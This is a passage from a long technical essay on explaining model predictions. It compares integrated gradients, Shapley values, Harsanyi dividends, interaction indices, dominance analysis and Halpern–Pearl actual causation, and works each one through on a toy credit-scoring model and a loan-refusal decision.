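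Completeness provides a check on the approximation. With ten points, taken at the end of each step, the attributions for b²c are 0.77 and 0.385, which sum to 1.155 when they should sum to 1. With a hundred points, the sum is 1.015. If the sum is too far from the correct total, the program needs more points, but a close match doesn't prove that each attribution is right, since errors can cancel.

### Black images and average applicants

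As with single-baseline Shapley values, an input that equals its baseline value always gets zero attribution. Sundararajan and colleagues recommended a black image as the baseline for object recognition because it shows no objects. Black pixels then get zero attribution, even when the object is a blackbird. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* gives the example of a patient whose blood sugar is 0. If the baseline is also 0, that reading gets zero attribution, even though it would be fatal.

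*Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) measured the effect of the baseline on 500 photographs with DiffID, a benchmark on which higher scores are better. Integrated gradients scored 0.156 with an all-zero image, 0.272 with an image of average color and 0.304 with a blurred copy of the photograph. The paper's own method replaces the straight line with a route that adds coarse structure before fine detail, and its scores stayed between 0.314 and 0.345. *Guided Integrated Gradients* (2021) also changes the route, moving the least important pixels first, and it assigned less credit outside the object in its example of a flower pot. Such routes may give cleaner pictures, but the choice of route also affects which input ranks highest.

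For tabular data, an obvious baseline is the average case. According to *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026), an average state may never occur, and even a line between two realistic states can pass through unrealistic ones. Suppose half of a lender's past applicants had clean files and the other half had both a missed payment and high balances. The average applicant has half a missed payment and half-high balances, and the credit formula gives them a score of 9. With this average as the baseline, our applicant's attributions are 12, 11 and 10, and the short history ranks first.

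### Averaging over many baselines

In *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*, Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019) proposed averaging attributions over many real baselines, as interventional Shapley values do, instead of using one averaged baseline. Their method, expected gradients, repeatedly draws a case from the training data and a random point on the line from that case to the one being explained. For each input, it multiplies the slope at that point by the difference in that input between the two cases, then averages the results over all the draws.

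In the lender's example, the past applicants scored either 0 or 30, with an average of 15, so there are 27 points to explain instead of 33. The clean files give attributions of 12, 16 and 14. The other files give 12, 0 and 0, because those applicants differ from ours only in their credit history. The averages are 12, 8 and 7. The short history still ranks first, and its share rises from 36 to 44 percent.

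Erion and colleagues found that expected gradients did better than integrated gradients on 17 of 18 benchmarks using synthetic data, mostly by small margins. They developed expected gradients partly to avoid an arbitrary baseline, but *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* points out that someone still has to choose the distribution the baselines come from.

### Trees and yes-or-no inputs

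Integrated gradients are calculated from a model's slopes, so they can't be used directly on decision trees, including the gradient-boosted trees common in credit scoring. A tree might add 10 points when card use exceeds 50 percent of the limit. Its output is flat on both sides of that threshold, so the slope is zero everywhere except at the jump, where it doesn't exist. Adding up the slopes gives zero, although the score has risen by 10. For this reason, Feng and colleagues, who worked at the bank Wells Fargo, recommend single-baseline Shapley values for tabular data.

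Categories such as words or occupations have no values in between, but neural networks often convert them into lists of numbers, called embeddings. The slope of the output can be calculated with respect to those numbers. For text, Sundararajan and colleagues used a list of zeros as the baseline, though they acknowledged that it corresponds to no valid input.

With yes-or-no inputs the formula may run without trouble and still give arbitrary results. We could replace the joint term in the credit model, 24BC, with 24B²C or 24BC². Since B and C are always 0 or 1 in real files, every possible applicant would keep the same score, and the Shapley values would stay at 12, 16 and 14. The integrated gradients would change:

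| Joint term | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24BC | 12 | 16 | 14 |
| 24B²C | 12 | 20 | 10 |
| 24BC² | 12 | 12 | 18 |

Training data of only zeros and ones cannot distinguish between these three models. Whether the missed payment or the high balances get the larger attribution depends on the scores the model would give to people with a fraction of a missed payment.

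## How interactions limit additive attribution

Shapley values and integrated gradients both gave the missed payment 16 points and the high balances 14. Both methods had to divide the 24 points that the credit model adds only when the two occur together, and rewriting the joint term as 24B²C was enough to make their divisions differ. An attribution therefore depends partly on the model and partly on the method's rule for sharing joint effects. Game theory has a standard way to separate these two influences.

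### Dividends

The dividend of a set of inputs is the part of the output that belongs to the set as a whole and to no smaller set within it. *On Harsanyi Dividends and Asymmetric Values* (Dehez, 2015) credits John Harsanyi with introducing the idea in 1959.

We find dividends by working up from the smallest sets. A single input's dividend is what it adds to the baseline on its own: 12 for the short history (A), 4 for the missed payment (B) and 2 for the high balances (C). A pair's dividend is what the pair adds beyond its members' own dividends. B and C together score 30, so theirs is 30 − 4 − 2 = 24. The general formula is

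d(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S| − |T|) v(T)

where the sum runs over every set T inside S, including the empty set and S itself. The remaining sets (A with B, A with C, and all three inputs) have dividends of zero. The dividends sum to 42, and here they match the coefficients in the model's formula. But the calculation uses only the eight scores, so it also works for a model whose formula is too complicated to read.

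Dividends still depend on the value function, and therefore on the baseline. If the baseline applicant already has a missed payment, the joint dividend disappears and its 24 points become part of C's own dividend. Bordt and von Luxburg (2022) prove in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back* that value functions and ways of breaking a model into such parts correspond one to one. So even the claim that two inputs interacted in a particular case depends on what the case is compared with, which should be stated.

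Harsanyi showed that the Shapley value splits every dividend equally among the members of its set, so B and C each get 12 of the 24 joint points, as the symmetry axiom requires. Equal splitting is a sensible convention about credit, but we could give B three quarters of the joint points without changing the model's score for any applicant. Game theorists sometimes split dividends unequally. In 1953, Shapley considered treating interchangeable players differently, and Dehez explains that the weights represent asymmetries that the game doesn't contain. With weights of three to one, B would get 22 points and C would get 8, and B would account for more than half the score.

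Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Distributing Synergy Functions*, extend this picture to continuous inputs. They describe attribution methods by how each distributes synergies, the joint parts of the output, and conclude that researchers need to settle their goals and context before choosing a method.

### How far the split can change the ranking

Game theorists call the set of all attributions we can get by dividing each joint dividend among its members in non-negative shares the selectope, or the Harsanyi set. Derks, Haller and Peters (2000), in *The selectope for cooperative games*, construct it by assigning each dividend whole to one member, in every possible way, and then including all weighted averages of the results.

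The credit model has only one joint dividend to assign, worth 24 points. Giving it all to B makes the attributions 12, 28 and 2, and giving it all to C makes them 12, 4 and 26.

| Input | Lowest | Shapley value | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, short history | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| B, missed payment | 4 | 16 | 28 |
| C, high balances | 2 | 14 | 26 |

B and C always have 30 points between them, so at least one of them has 15 or more and A can never rank first. Almost everything else about the ranking depends on the rule:

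| B's share of the joint points | Ranking |
|---|---|
| Below 33 percent | C, A, B |
| 33 to 46 percent | C, B, A |
| 46 to 58 percent | B, C, A |
| Above 58 percent | B, A, C |

The equal split is in the third row, near the boundary where C replaces B as the leading input. B has more than half of the total score only if it gets at least 71 percent of the joint points.

An input's lowest possible attribution is its own dividend plus every negative joint dividend it takes part in, and its highest is its own dividend plus every positive one. If one input's lowest value exceeds every other input's highest, it has the highest attribution under every rule. This condition is also necessary, because a single rule can give one input its lowest value and any other input its highest at the same time.

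Varying the size of the interaction shows where the safe case ends. If the joint term is worth k points instead of 24, B can get at most 4 + k. The short history (A), fixed at 12, therefore leads under every rule when k is below 8. It leads under only some rules when k is between 8 and 18, and under none when k is above 18. Shapley values move the lead from A to B at k = 16 because B's value, 4 + k/2, passes 12 there, though nothing else in the model changes at that point.

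Joint dividends can also be negative, as when two warning signs overlap. *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal, 2020) found that most of the influential pairs in a model of Boston house prices had negative joint dividends, probably because the inputs were correlated.

Dehez reports that if all dividends are non-negative, the selectope, which is the set of attributions produced by splitting the dividends in every possible way, is the same as the set produced by averaging over orderings with every possible weighting. With mixed signs, the selectope is larger. In the model 6xy − 6xyz, with every input at 1 and a baseline of 0, x adds between 0 and 6 in every ordering, but a splitting rule could give it anything from −6 to 6. Someone who finds −6 absurd for an input that never lowers the output could restrict the test to attributions that average over orderings,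 which would make the safe case easier to meet.

A model with n inputs has 2^n − 1 dividends, and those for large groups of inputs are difficult to estimate in practice. On an artificial checkerboard function with ten inputs, Bordt and von Luxburg could estimate a three-way interaction precisely. They could also reliably detect a seven-way interaction, but estimating it precisely would have required too many samples to be feasible.

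### Merging and splitting inputs

Developers choose which inputs a model lists separately, and that choice affects each input's share of the attribution. Suppose a model multiplies three inputs, a, b and c, which all equal 1, and the baseline for each is 0. The output is 1 only when all three inputs are 1, so Shapley values attribute one third of it to each. If a developer merges b and c into a single input that equals 1 when both do, the output stays the same, but a's share rises to one half because it now splits the output with one other input instead of two.

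Shapley values behave this way whenever an interaction involves at least two of the merged inputs and at least one other input. Merging B and C in the credit model doesn't have this effect, because their joint dividend involves no other input, and the merged input gets 30.

Splitting an input can distort the attribution more. Suppose the lender records a missed payment in two fields, one for a payment more than 30 days late and one for an overdue sum above $100, and the model counts a missed payment only if both apply. The 4 points are now a joint dividend of two fields, and the 24 points are a joint dividend of three. Each new field gets 2 + 8 = 10 points, as do the high balances, and the short history keeps its 12. The short history moves from last place to first, even though every applicant's score stays the same.

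Requiring a merged pair to receive exactly the sum of its members' attributions does not avoid this. *Faith-Shap* (Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar, 2022) discusses such an axiom, known as 2-efficiency. The Banzhaf value, which averages an input's marginal contributions over all coalitions with equal weight, satisfies it. In abc, each input gets one quarter, and the merged bc gets one half, as required. But the merger still raises a's attribution from one quarter to one half. The Banzhaf value also isn't additive, because the three original attributions sum to only three quarters of the output.

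### Effects that cancel, and shares above 100 percent

Bordt and von Luxburg point out that an input can get an attribution of zero while taking part in several interactions, if these have different signs. A single interaction is enough if the input's share of it cancels the input's own dividend. In the model 6x − 12xy, with both inputs at 1 and a baseline of 0, x has a dividend of 6 and gets half of the interaction's −12, so its attribution is zero. Yet removing x would raise the output from −6 to 0.

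Percentages are also hard to interpret when attributions have opposite signs. Suppose our applicant has a steady job, which lowers the score by 30 points regardless of the other inputs. The score is now 12. The attributions of the other three inputs haven't changed, but they now amount to 100, 133 and 117 percent of the score, and the job's is −250 percent. The four percentages sum to 100, but it is unclear what it would mean for a missed payment to account for 133 percent of a score.

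Ignoring the signs and dividing by the sum of the sizes, which is 72, gives the missed payment a share of 22 percent. This is a share of all the upward and downward movement added together, so it cannot support a claim that an input supplied some fraction of the score.

Measures that aren't additive can sum to more than 100 percent even when every effect has the same sign. For instance, the changes from removing the original three inputs one at a time sum to 157 percent of the score.

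### Giving interactions their own numbers

Several methods report numbers for combinations of inputs as well as for single ones. Most of them start from the same quantity, which compares the joint effect of inputs i and j with their separate effects when the inputs in a set T are already present:

v(T ∪ {i, j}) − v(T ∪ {i}) − v(T ∪ {j}) + v(T)

For B and C this is 24, with or without A. In most models it varies with T, and the methods average it differently.

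Michel Grabisch and Marc Roubens gave the Shapley interaction index its general form in 1999. The index uses weights like those of the Shapley value, and its value for each single input is the ordinary Shapley value. For the credit model, the values are 12, 16 and 14 for the single inputs and 24 for the interaction between B and C. These sum to 66, which counts the joint points twice, because the values for B and C already include them.

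Bordt and von Luxburg's n-Shapley values remove the double counting. The user picks n, the size of the largest combination of inputs that gets its own number. Setting n = 1 gives the ordinary Shapley values. With n = 2, half of every pair interaction is subtracted from the value of each input in the pair, so the credit model's inputs get 12, 4 and 2, and the pair gets 24. When n equals the number of inputs, the values are the dividends.

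Dhamdhere and colleagues' Shapley–Taylor index also sets a maximum combination size. It gives every combination below that size exactly its dividend and distributes the dividends of larger combinations among those at the maximum size. Tsai and colleagues' Faith-Shap fits numbers to the inputs and combinations so that their sums come as close as possible to the value of every coalition and exactly match the values of the empty and full coalitions.

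Bordt and von Luxburg prove that n-Shapley values, Shapley–Taylor and Faith-Shap agree whenever the model has no interactions above the chosen size, provided that the value function is interventional or the inputs are independent. The three methods therefore agree on the credit model if we allow pairs, but they can disagree when a model has larger interactions. The results below show what each method reports for two models with three inputs, all equal to 1, when it can report nothing larger than a pair. One model is the product abc, and the other is a majority vote, which returns 1 if at least two inputs are 1.

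| Method | abc: each input | abc: each pair | Majority: each input | Majority: each pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley interaction index | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 0 |
| n-Shapley, n = 2 | −1/6 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Faith-Shap | −1/6 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Shapley–Taylor | 0 | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 |

Shapley–Taylor attributes the majority vote entirely to pair interactions, while the other three methods assign it none. Dhamdhere and colleagues think the Shapley–Taylor result is the reasonable one, since no single vote achieves anything on its own. They also object that other indices produce main effects with the wrong sign. The −1/6 in the table is an example, because no input ever lowers the product.

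Tsai and colleagues reply that Shapley–Taylor scores an individual input only by its effect alone, ignoring its effect in larger coalitions. In their example, eleven people work on a task that needs at least two. Each contributes one unit, but every pair loses a tenth of a unit through friction. Shapley–Taylor gives each person 0 and each pair +0.1, as if people helped each other. The Shapley interaction index gives each pair 0. Faith-Shap gives each person 0.95 and each pair −0.091, close to the 1 and −0.1 used to build the example. Both sides appeal to intuitions about particular examples, and the majority vote and the eleven workers support different indices.

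Interaction indices can still show effects that single attributions hide. Tsai and colleagues applied Faith-Shap to a language model that classified film reviews as positive or negative. In a review beginning "I have Never forgot this movie", the words "Never" and "forgot" each pushed the prediction toward negative, but their interaction was strongly positive. An explanation with only one number per word would have had to combine that interaction with the words' separate negative effects.

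### Two other ways to report a joint effect

Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee (2020), in *Explaining Explanations*, apply integrated gradients twice. An input's attribution is a function of all the inputs, so a second round can divide that attribution among the inputs. They call the method Integrated Hessians, after the table of second derivatives it uses. In the credit model, B's attribution is 4B + 12BC. The second round credits 10 of its 16 points to B itself and 6 to C. By the same calculation, C's 14 points divide into 8 for C itself and 6 for B. The method therefore reports 10 for B, 8 for C and 12 for the pair, although B alone adds only 4 points to a clean file.

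Integrated Hessians can separate cases that integrated gradients cannot. Janizek and colleagues use a network that gives a high output when exactly one of two inputs is on. Integrated gradients assign zero to each input whether both are off or both are on. Integrated Hessians show that when both are on, a negative interaction cancels the two inputs' positive effects.

*How does this interaction affect me?* (Tsang, Rambhatla and Liu, 2020) argues that the size of an interaction is often the wrong thing to report. If a review calls a film "bad" and "awful", the combined effect of the two words is less negative than the sum of their separate effects, so their interaction is positive. A reader who sees a positive number next to two negative words will probably misunderstand it. The paper's method, Archipelago, looks for pairs of inputs that interact and merges overlapping pairs, so that no input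 belongs to more than one group. It then scores each group by setting its members to their actual values and all other inputs to the baseline. For the credit model, it scores A at 12 and B and C together at 30.

Scoring interacting inputs as a group avoids dividing their joint points, and the group scores add up to the total if the groups don't interact. But the groups can become very large. If A also interacted with B, all three inputs would form one group with a score of 42, and the applicant couldn't tell from that score which input mattered most.

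| Method | A | B | C | B and C jointly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley values | 12 | 16 | 14 | not reported |
| Shapley interaction index | 12 | 16 | 14 | 24 |
| n-Shapley (n = 2), Shapley–Taylor, Faith-Shap | 12 | 4 | 2 | 24 |
| Integrated Hessians | 12 | 10 | 8 | 12 |
| Archipelago | 12 | not reported | not reported | 30 |

All of these methods give the same attribution to the short history, which doesn't interact with any other input. The joint effect of B and C is 12 if we mean a second-round attribution, 24 if we mean the excess over their separate effects, and 30 if we mean everything that the two inputs add together.

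### Interactions and correlations across a whole dataset

Inputs that don't interact in the model may still carry the same information, which further complicates global importance. *Disentangling Interactions and Dependencies in Feature Attribution* (König, Günther and von Luxburg, 2024) introduces a method called DIP to separate the effects of interactions from those of shared information. DIP measures importance as the variance in an outcome that an input can explain.

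In one example, students gain 4 exam points for doing their homework and 4 for studying at least ten hours. Half the students do their homework, half study that long, and three quarters do either both or neither. The variance of the exam results is 12. Homework alone explains 9 of this, or 75 percent, and so does studying alone. These shares add up to 150 percent because a student who does one probably does the other. DIP splits the variance into 9 for each input alone, 0 for interaction and −6 for dependence, which sum to 12.

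The effects of interaction and dependence can also cancel out. König and colleagues compare two situations in which each of two inputs explains half the variance alone and the two together explain all of it. In one, the inputs are independent and their effects add up. In the other, the inputs are correlated and interact, and the gain of 26 percent from the interaction exactly offsets the loss from the correlation. Any importance score that uses only the variance explained by each subset is therefore the same in both situations.

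Interactions also affect importance scores on real data. König and colleagues studied a popular score that measures how much worse a model predicts when it is refitted without one input. For California house prices, longitude and latitude scored highest, mostly because of interactions, since both are needed to specify a location. A home's proximity to the ocean scored low, although it predicted prices well by itself, because the coordinates could replace it. In data on 6,496 wines, citric acidity looked irrelevant by this score but was one of the best single predictors of quality.

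DIP explains where such a score comes from, but it doesn't assign separate shares of the interaction to longitude and latitude. Removing either feature removes the entire interaction.

### Whether joint effects have owners at all

Lewontin argued in 1974 that when one man mixes mortar and another lays bricks, the wall cannot be divided into separate contributions, because what the mixer adds depends on whether the bricklayer is there. The missed payment's effect likewise depends on the high balances. It adds 4 points without them and 28 with them, and nothing in the model makes either figure, or the 16 in between, its true contribution.

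The argument is sound for the joint points, but the splitting ranges show that several conclusions hold however those points are divided. Under every rule, the short history contributed 12 points relative to a clean file, B and C together contributed 30, and the short history was not the largest contributor. If the interaction had been worth 5 points instead of 24, the short history would have been the largest contributor under every rule, even though B and C still interacted.

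The usual reply to Lewontin is that a division can be fair and useful without being a causal fact. Business partners have to split their profits even when neither would have earned anything alone. *Revenue sharing at music streaming platforms* (2023) uses the Harsanyi set to analyze how to divide streaming revenue. Dehez calls the Shapley value "more of a normative tool" because it requires equal treatment of equals.

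This reply works better for people than for inputs. Two partners who contributed equally have equal claims, and one who got less could reasonably complain, but an input such as a missed payment has no claim to a share. The remaining case for equal splitting is practical. A lender that uses the same rule for every applicant can compare and check the resulting numbers. *Beyond Shapley Values* (Il Idrissi, Fernandes Machado and Charpentier, 2025) takes roughly this view. It describes choosing a division rule as choosing how to summarize the values of all the coalitions in one number per input. It holds that the attributions should sum to the output, but that Shapley's other axioms do little to justify using his value to explain models.

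The proportional marginal effects rule arguably does better than Shapley values in one example. The outcome is the sum of two independent inputs, and a third input has no effect but is correlated with one of them. If the correlation is 0.8, Shapley values assign 16 percent of the variance to the third input. Proportional marginal effects assign it zero and the other two inputs 50 percent each.

An additive attribution can be a useful summary and still be a poor basis for naming a single main reason. If the lender assigned 55% of the joint points to the card balances and 45% to the missed payment, rather than half to each, every score and decision would stay the same, but the refusal letter would give the card balances as the main reason instead of the missed payment.

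## Ways to define a dominant input

Statisticians have a similar problem with regressions when several correlated predictors explain the same outcome and it isn't obvious which matters most. One approach is to compare the predictors two at a time, which doesn't require dividing joint effects among them.

### Comparing two inputs in every coalition

The psychologist David Budescu introduced this method, called dominance analysis, in 1993. Azen and Budescu (2006), in *Comparing Predictors in Multivariate Regression Models*, describe it as comparing what two predictors add to R² across all subset models. R² is the share of the variation in an outcome that a regression explains, and a subset model is a regression that uses only some of the predictors. There are three levels of dominance:

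- Complete dominance: one predictor adds more than the other to every subset model that contains neither.
- Conditional dominance: one predictor adds more than the other on average at every model size.
- General dominance: one predictor adds more than the other on average over all the sizes.

The levels form a hierarchy in which complete dominance implies conditional dominance, which implies general dominance. *Timescale mediates the effects of environmental controls on water temperature* explains this hierarchy and uses the levels to rank influences on streams.

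We can apply the method to a single credit score by replacing R² with the score and the subset models with coalitions. Two coalitions contain neither the missed payment (B) nor the high balances (C): the clean file and the file with only a short history (A). B adds 4 points to each and C adds 2, so B completely dominates C.

The joint points don't affect this result, because the comparison never uses a file that contains both B and C. Even if the interaction were worth 2,400 points, B would still completely dominate C by 4 points to 2. Because of this dominance, B gets a higher attribution than C from Shapley values and from any other method that weights coalitions only by their size. A rule that favors C when splitting the joint points can still reverse the order.

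The short history and the missed payment are harder to rank:

| Already present | A adds | B adds |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 12 | 4 |
| C | 12 | 28 |

Neither A nor B completely dominates the other, because A adds more to a clean file and B adds more once the balances are high. The same is true of A and C. A adds 12 points both to a clean file and to one with a missed payment, while C adds 2 points to the clean file and 26 to the one with a missed payment.

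If the joint term were worth less than 8 points, A (the short history) would completely dominate both of the other inputs. But B (the missed payment) cannot completely dominate A however large the joint term is, because B always adds less than A to a clean file. With a joint term of 1,000 points, A would supply 12 of the applicant's 1,018 points, and B still wouldn't completely dominate it. Complete dominance therefore seems too strict a test for explaining one refusal. The applicant's file isn't clean, so the effect of a missed payment on a clean file shouldn't be enough by itself to rule out dominance.

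### Averages by coalition size

Conditional dominance averages each input's marginal contributions separately for each coalition size:

| Number of inputs already present | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 4 | 2 |
| 1 | 12 | 16 | 14 |
| 2 | 12 | 28 | 26 |
| Average | 12 | 16 | 14 |

B conditionally dominates C, but neither A nor B conditionally dominates the other, because A leads in the top row and B leads in the next two. Only general dominance, in the last row, puts B first overall. Chang and Chen (2025) note in *Understanding and Using the Relative Importance Measures Based on Orthogonalization and Reallocation* that general dominance coincides with the Shapley value. Acemoglu, Kleiber and Urban (2026) write in *Variable Importance in Generalized Linear Models* that averaging contributions to R² in this way apparently goes back to a 1980 book by Lindeman and two co-authors, and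 that researchers in other fields have reinvented it several times.

The stricter levels also often fail to identify a single dominant input in practice. In *Comparing Facets of Emotion Dysregulation as Daily Cannabis Use Predictors*, Smith, West and Keen (2026) surveyed 353 undergraduates and compared six kinds of difficulty with managing emotions as predictors of how many times a day a student used cannabis. Impulsivity and a lack of coping strategies each completely dominated two of the other kinds, but neither completely dominated the other. Impulsivity came first on both conditional and general dominance. *Strategic behavior of large language models and the role of game structure*, which used the method to compare influences on how language models play games, describes complete dominance as rare in practice.

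Researchers most often report general dominance, according to *On the Relative Importance of Different Factors Explaining Health Plan Choices*, a study of Swiss health insurance. All three levels agreed in that study, so reporting only one lost no information. For our applicant, reporting only the last row would hide that A and B swap places.

Even an input that clearly ranks first may not matter much. The regression in which impulsivity ranked first explained only about 10 percent of the variation in cannabis use. Acemoglu and colleagues warn that a predictor can account for a large share of a model's fit and still have limited relevance if the model fits poorly. Similarly, an input could account for most of the gap between an applicant and the baseline when that gap is only two points.

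Moving from regressions to single predictions also creates a problem with signs. Acemoglu and colleagues want a measure of fit that never falls when the analyst adds a predictor, and they point out that predictions don't generally behave this way. For example, our applicant's steady job lowers the risk score by 30 points. If we rank inputs by how much they raise the score, the job comes last. If we rank them by how much they change it in either direction, the job completely dominates every other input, because none of the others ever changes the score by more than 28. It would be odd to call the job the dominant reason for a refusal, so a definition meant for refusals should probably consider only inputs that raised the score.

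### The largest share and more than half

Once each input has a single number, "dominant" can still mean either having the largest share (a plurality) or having more than half (a majority). The missed payment has a plurality, with 38 percent of the score, but no input has a majority.

If no attribution is negative, at most one input can have a majority, and that input also has the plurality.

A plurality is more sensitive than a majority to how finely the developers divide the information. When the lender recorded the missed payment in two fields, the short history moved into first place, but its share of the score stayed at 29 percent. In an ordinary scorecard, with no interactions, splitting the competing inputs can't give an input a majority, though an input that has a majority can lose it by being split.

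B and C together account for 71 percent of the credit model's score under every splitting rule. This is a good reason to think that the combination of a missed payment and high balances produced most of the score, but that conclusion is about the pair rather than a single input.

### From the score to the decision

*Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency* (Watson, Gultchin and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a loan applicant, Anne, who probably cares less about why her credit score is exactly what it is than about why it falls below a threshold such as 700. We can explain the decision directly by giving each coalition a value of 1 if the lender would refuse the loan and 0 if not, then computing Shapley values as before.

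If the lender refuses everyone who scores 20 or more, the only coalitions it refuses are B with C and all three inputs. A never changes the decision, so the values are 0 for A and 1/2 each for B and C. If the threshold is 10 instead, A is enough alone, and so are B and C together. A triggers the refusal in four of the six orders in which the inputs can join, so the values are 2/3 for A and 1/6 each for B and C. Lowering the threshold makes the short history dominant instead of irrelevant, although the applicant's score is still 42 and its attributions are still 12, 16 and 14.

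The results for every whole-number cut-off from 1 to 42 are as follows:

| Refuse at or above | But-for factors | Sufficient alone | Decision value of A | Decision value of B | Decision value of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | none | A, B, C | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 3 to 4 | none | A, B | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 5 to 12 | none | A | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| 13 to 14 | none | none | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 15 to 16 | B | none | 1/6 | 2/3 | 1/6 |
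| 17 to 30 | B, C | none | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 31 to 42 | A, B, C | none | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

A but-for factor is an input without which the lender would have approved the loan. There can be several of these, or none, and the same is true of inputs that are sufficient alone. In a model like this one, where no input lowers the score, one input can't be sufficient while a different one is necessary, because if A alone leads to a refusal, removing B can't prevent it.

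An input's attribution for the score is exactly the sum of its decision values over all 42 cut-offs. This follows from the additivity axiom, because the score equals the number of cut-offs from 1 to 42 that it reaches. For A, the sum is 2 × 1/3 + 2 × 1/2 + 8 × 2/3 + 2 × 1/3 + 2 × 1/6 + 14 × 0 + 12 × 1/3 = 12. The same calculation gives 16 for B and 14 for C.

The attribution for a score thus combines every cut-off the lender might have used, including the 41 it didn't. The missed payment has the highest total, but it ranks first alone at only two cut-offs, while the short history does so at eight. Someone who wants to explain a particular refusal should use the cut-off that produced it.

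### What replaces the input in a but-for test

A but-for test depends on what would have happened if an input had been different, so it also needs a replacement value for that input. This doesn't show in our example because each input has only one alternative. *Causality-based Explanation of Classification Outcomes* (Bertossi, Li et al., 2020) describes an applicant, Alice, whose loan a bank has refused. The bank finds one earlier customer who got the loan and differed from Alice only in being born in Luxembourg. Being born there would have changed the decision, but Alice's birthplace is a poor explanation for the refusal, because most customers who differed from her only in their place of origin were also refused.

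Bertossi and colleagues therefore average over the possible replacements, weighting each by how common it is. Suppose 90 percent of a lender's applicants have no recent missed payment and 60 percent have low balances. With a cut-off of 20, B scores 0.9, C scores 0.6 and A scores 0. This breaks the tie between B and C in favor of the more unusual problem. People tend to cite unusual causes, but the tie-break depends on the other applicants, and C would score higher than B at a lender whose applicants often missed payments.

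The weights are also hard to estimate because, as with conditional Shapley values, a real sample rarely contains enough people who match the applicant. One solution that Bertossi and colleagues consider is to draw the replacement from the input's overall distribution.

They also prove that, in a model with n inputs, the part of an input's Shapley value that comes from joining last equals its but-for score divided by n. With our clean file as the baseline and a cut-off of 20, B's decision value of 1/2 consists of 1/3 from joining last and 1/6 from joining when only C is present. With a hundred inputs, joining last would contribute only 1/100, so an input may have been necessary even if its Shapley value is small.

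### Causes when no input was necessary

With a cut-off of 10, removing any single input leaves the refusal in place. The but-for test then finds no cause, so it must be incomplete. Philosophers often illustrate this problem with two children, Suzy and Billy, who both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock shatters it, and we want to call her throw the cause, even though Billy's rock would have shattered the bottle a moment later.

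Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl proposed a definition of "actual cause" that handles such cases. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) reviews three versions of it. In the two earlier versions, an event is a cause if the outcome would have depended on it had some other things been different. In the bottle example, the outcome would have depended on Suzy's throw if Billy hadn't thrown. Further conditions rule out Billy's throw as a cause, provided the description of the case includes whose rock hit the bottle.

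Under these versions, all three inputs are causes of the refusal at a cut-off of 10. If the applicant had no missed payment, the decision would depend on the short history, since the score would be 14 with it and 2 without it. If the applicant had a long history, the decision would depend on the missed payment and on the high balances. At a cut-off of 20, only B and C are causes, because A makes no difference to the decision in any situation.

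Halpern's modified version lets us hold other variables fixed only at their actual values. A cause can then be a set of inputs that must all change to alter the outcome, as long as changing only some of them wouldn't be enough. With a cut-off of 10, there are two such sets. Removing the short history and the missed payment leaves a score of 2, and removing the short history and the high balances leaves a score of 4. Removing the missed payment and the high balances leaves 12, which is still a refusal. The short history belongs to both sets and each of the other inputs belongs to only one, so this version distinguishes the short history from the other two inputs, while the earlier versions don't.

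Halpern also gives an example in which the amount of pollutant needed to kill the fish in a river determines which polluters are causes. One company dumps 100 kilograms, another dumps 60, and the fish die. If it takes 120 kilograms to kill the fish, both companies are causes. If it takes 50, the modified version treats the two together as the cause, though neither is a cause alone. If it takes 80, only the larger polluter is a cause under the modified version. Under the earlier versions, whether the smaller polluter is also a cause depends on whether the larger one could have dumped between 21 and 79 kilograms. Halpern says it isn't clear which answer is right in that case, and knows of no convincing way to show that any definition of causation is the right one.

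Actual causation can also depend on how a system reaches its decisions. Suppose a second lender refuses the same people as the lender with the cut-off of 10, but uses a checklist. Its software refuses anyone with a short history, and checks payments and balances only if the history is long enough. It therefore never checked our applicant's missed payment or high balances. If we include the steps of the checklist in the causal model, the short history is the only cause of the refusal at this lender, just as Suzy's throw is the only cause of the broken bottle. But the decision values are 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6 at both lenders, because Shapley values depend only on which coalitions lead to a refusal. An attribution method that uses only inputs and outputs can't distinguish the two lenders.

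### Degrees of responsibility

If all three inputs are causes, we still need a way to tell which was dominant. Chockler and Halpern's *Responsibility and Blame* adds a degree of responsibility to the Halpern–Pearl definition. If at least k other changes are needed before the outcome depends on an input, that input's degree of responsibility is 1/(k + 1). A but-for cause needs no other changes, so its degree is 1, and something that isn't a cause has a degree of 0. When a candidate wins an election by 6 votes to 5, each of the six supporters has a degree of 1. When the candidate wins 11–0, five other voters would have to switch sides before any one vote mattered, so each supporter has a degree of 1/6.

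With a cut-off of 20, B and C each have a degree of responsibility of 1. With a cut-off of 10, all three inputs have a degree of 1/2, because each matters only after one other input is changed. The Shapley values for the same decision are 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6. The two measures differ because the degree of responsibility depends only on the easiest way to make an input matter, while Shapley values average over all the ways. The short history matters when the file is otherwise clean, when there is only a missed payment, and when there are only high balances, while the missed payment matters only when the balances are high and the history is long.

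Chockler and Halpern acknowledge that their measure might be better called a degree of "criticality". One of their examples is a porch that can bear 999 pounds. One person dumps 900 pounds of garbage on it, another dumps 100, and it collapses. It seems that the person who dumped 900 pounds should bear more of the responsibility. But each load was necessary, so the formula gives both people a degree of 1. (The paper puts it at 1/2, which doesn't fit its own definition.)

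One suggestion is to weight each contribution by its size. This gives 0.9 and 0.1 if either load would have broken the porch by itself. If both loads were needed, though, each load makes a difference without any other change, so the weighted formula still gives both a 1. Weighting also wouldn't separate the missed payment from the high balances at the cut-off of 20.

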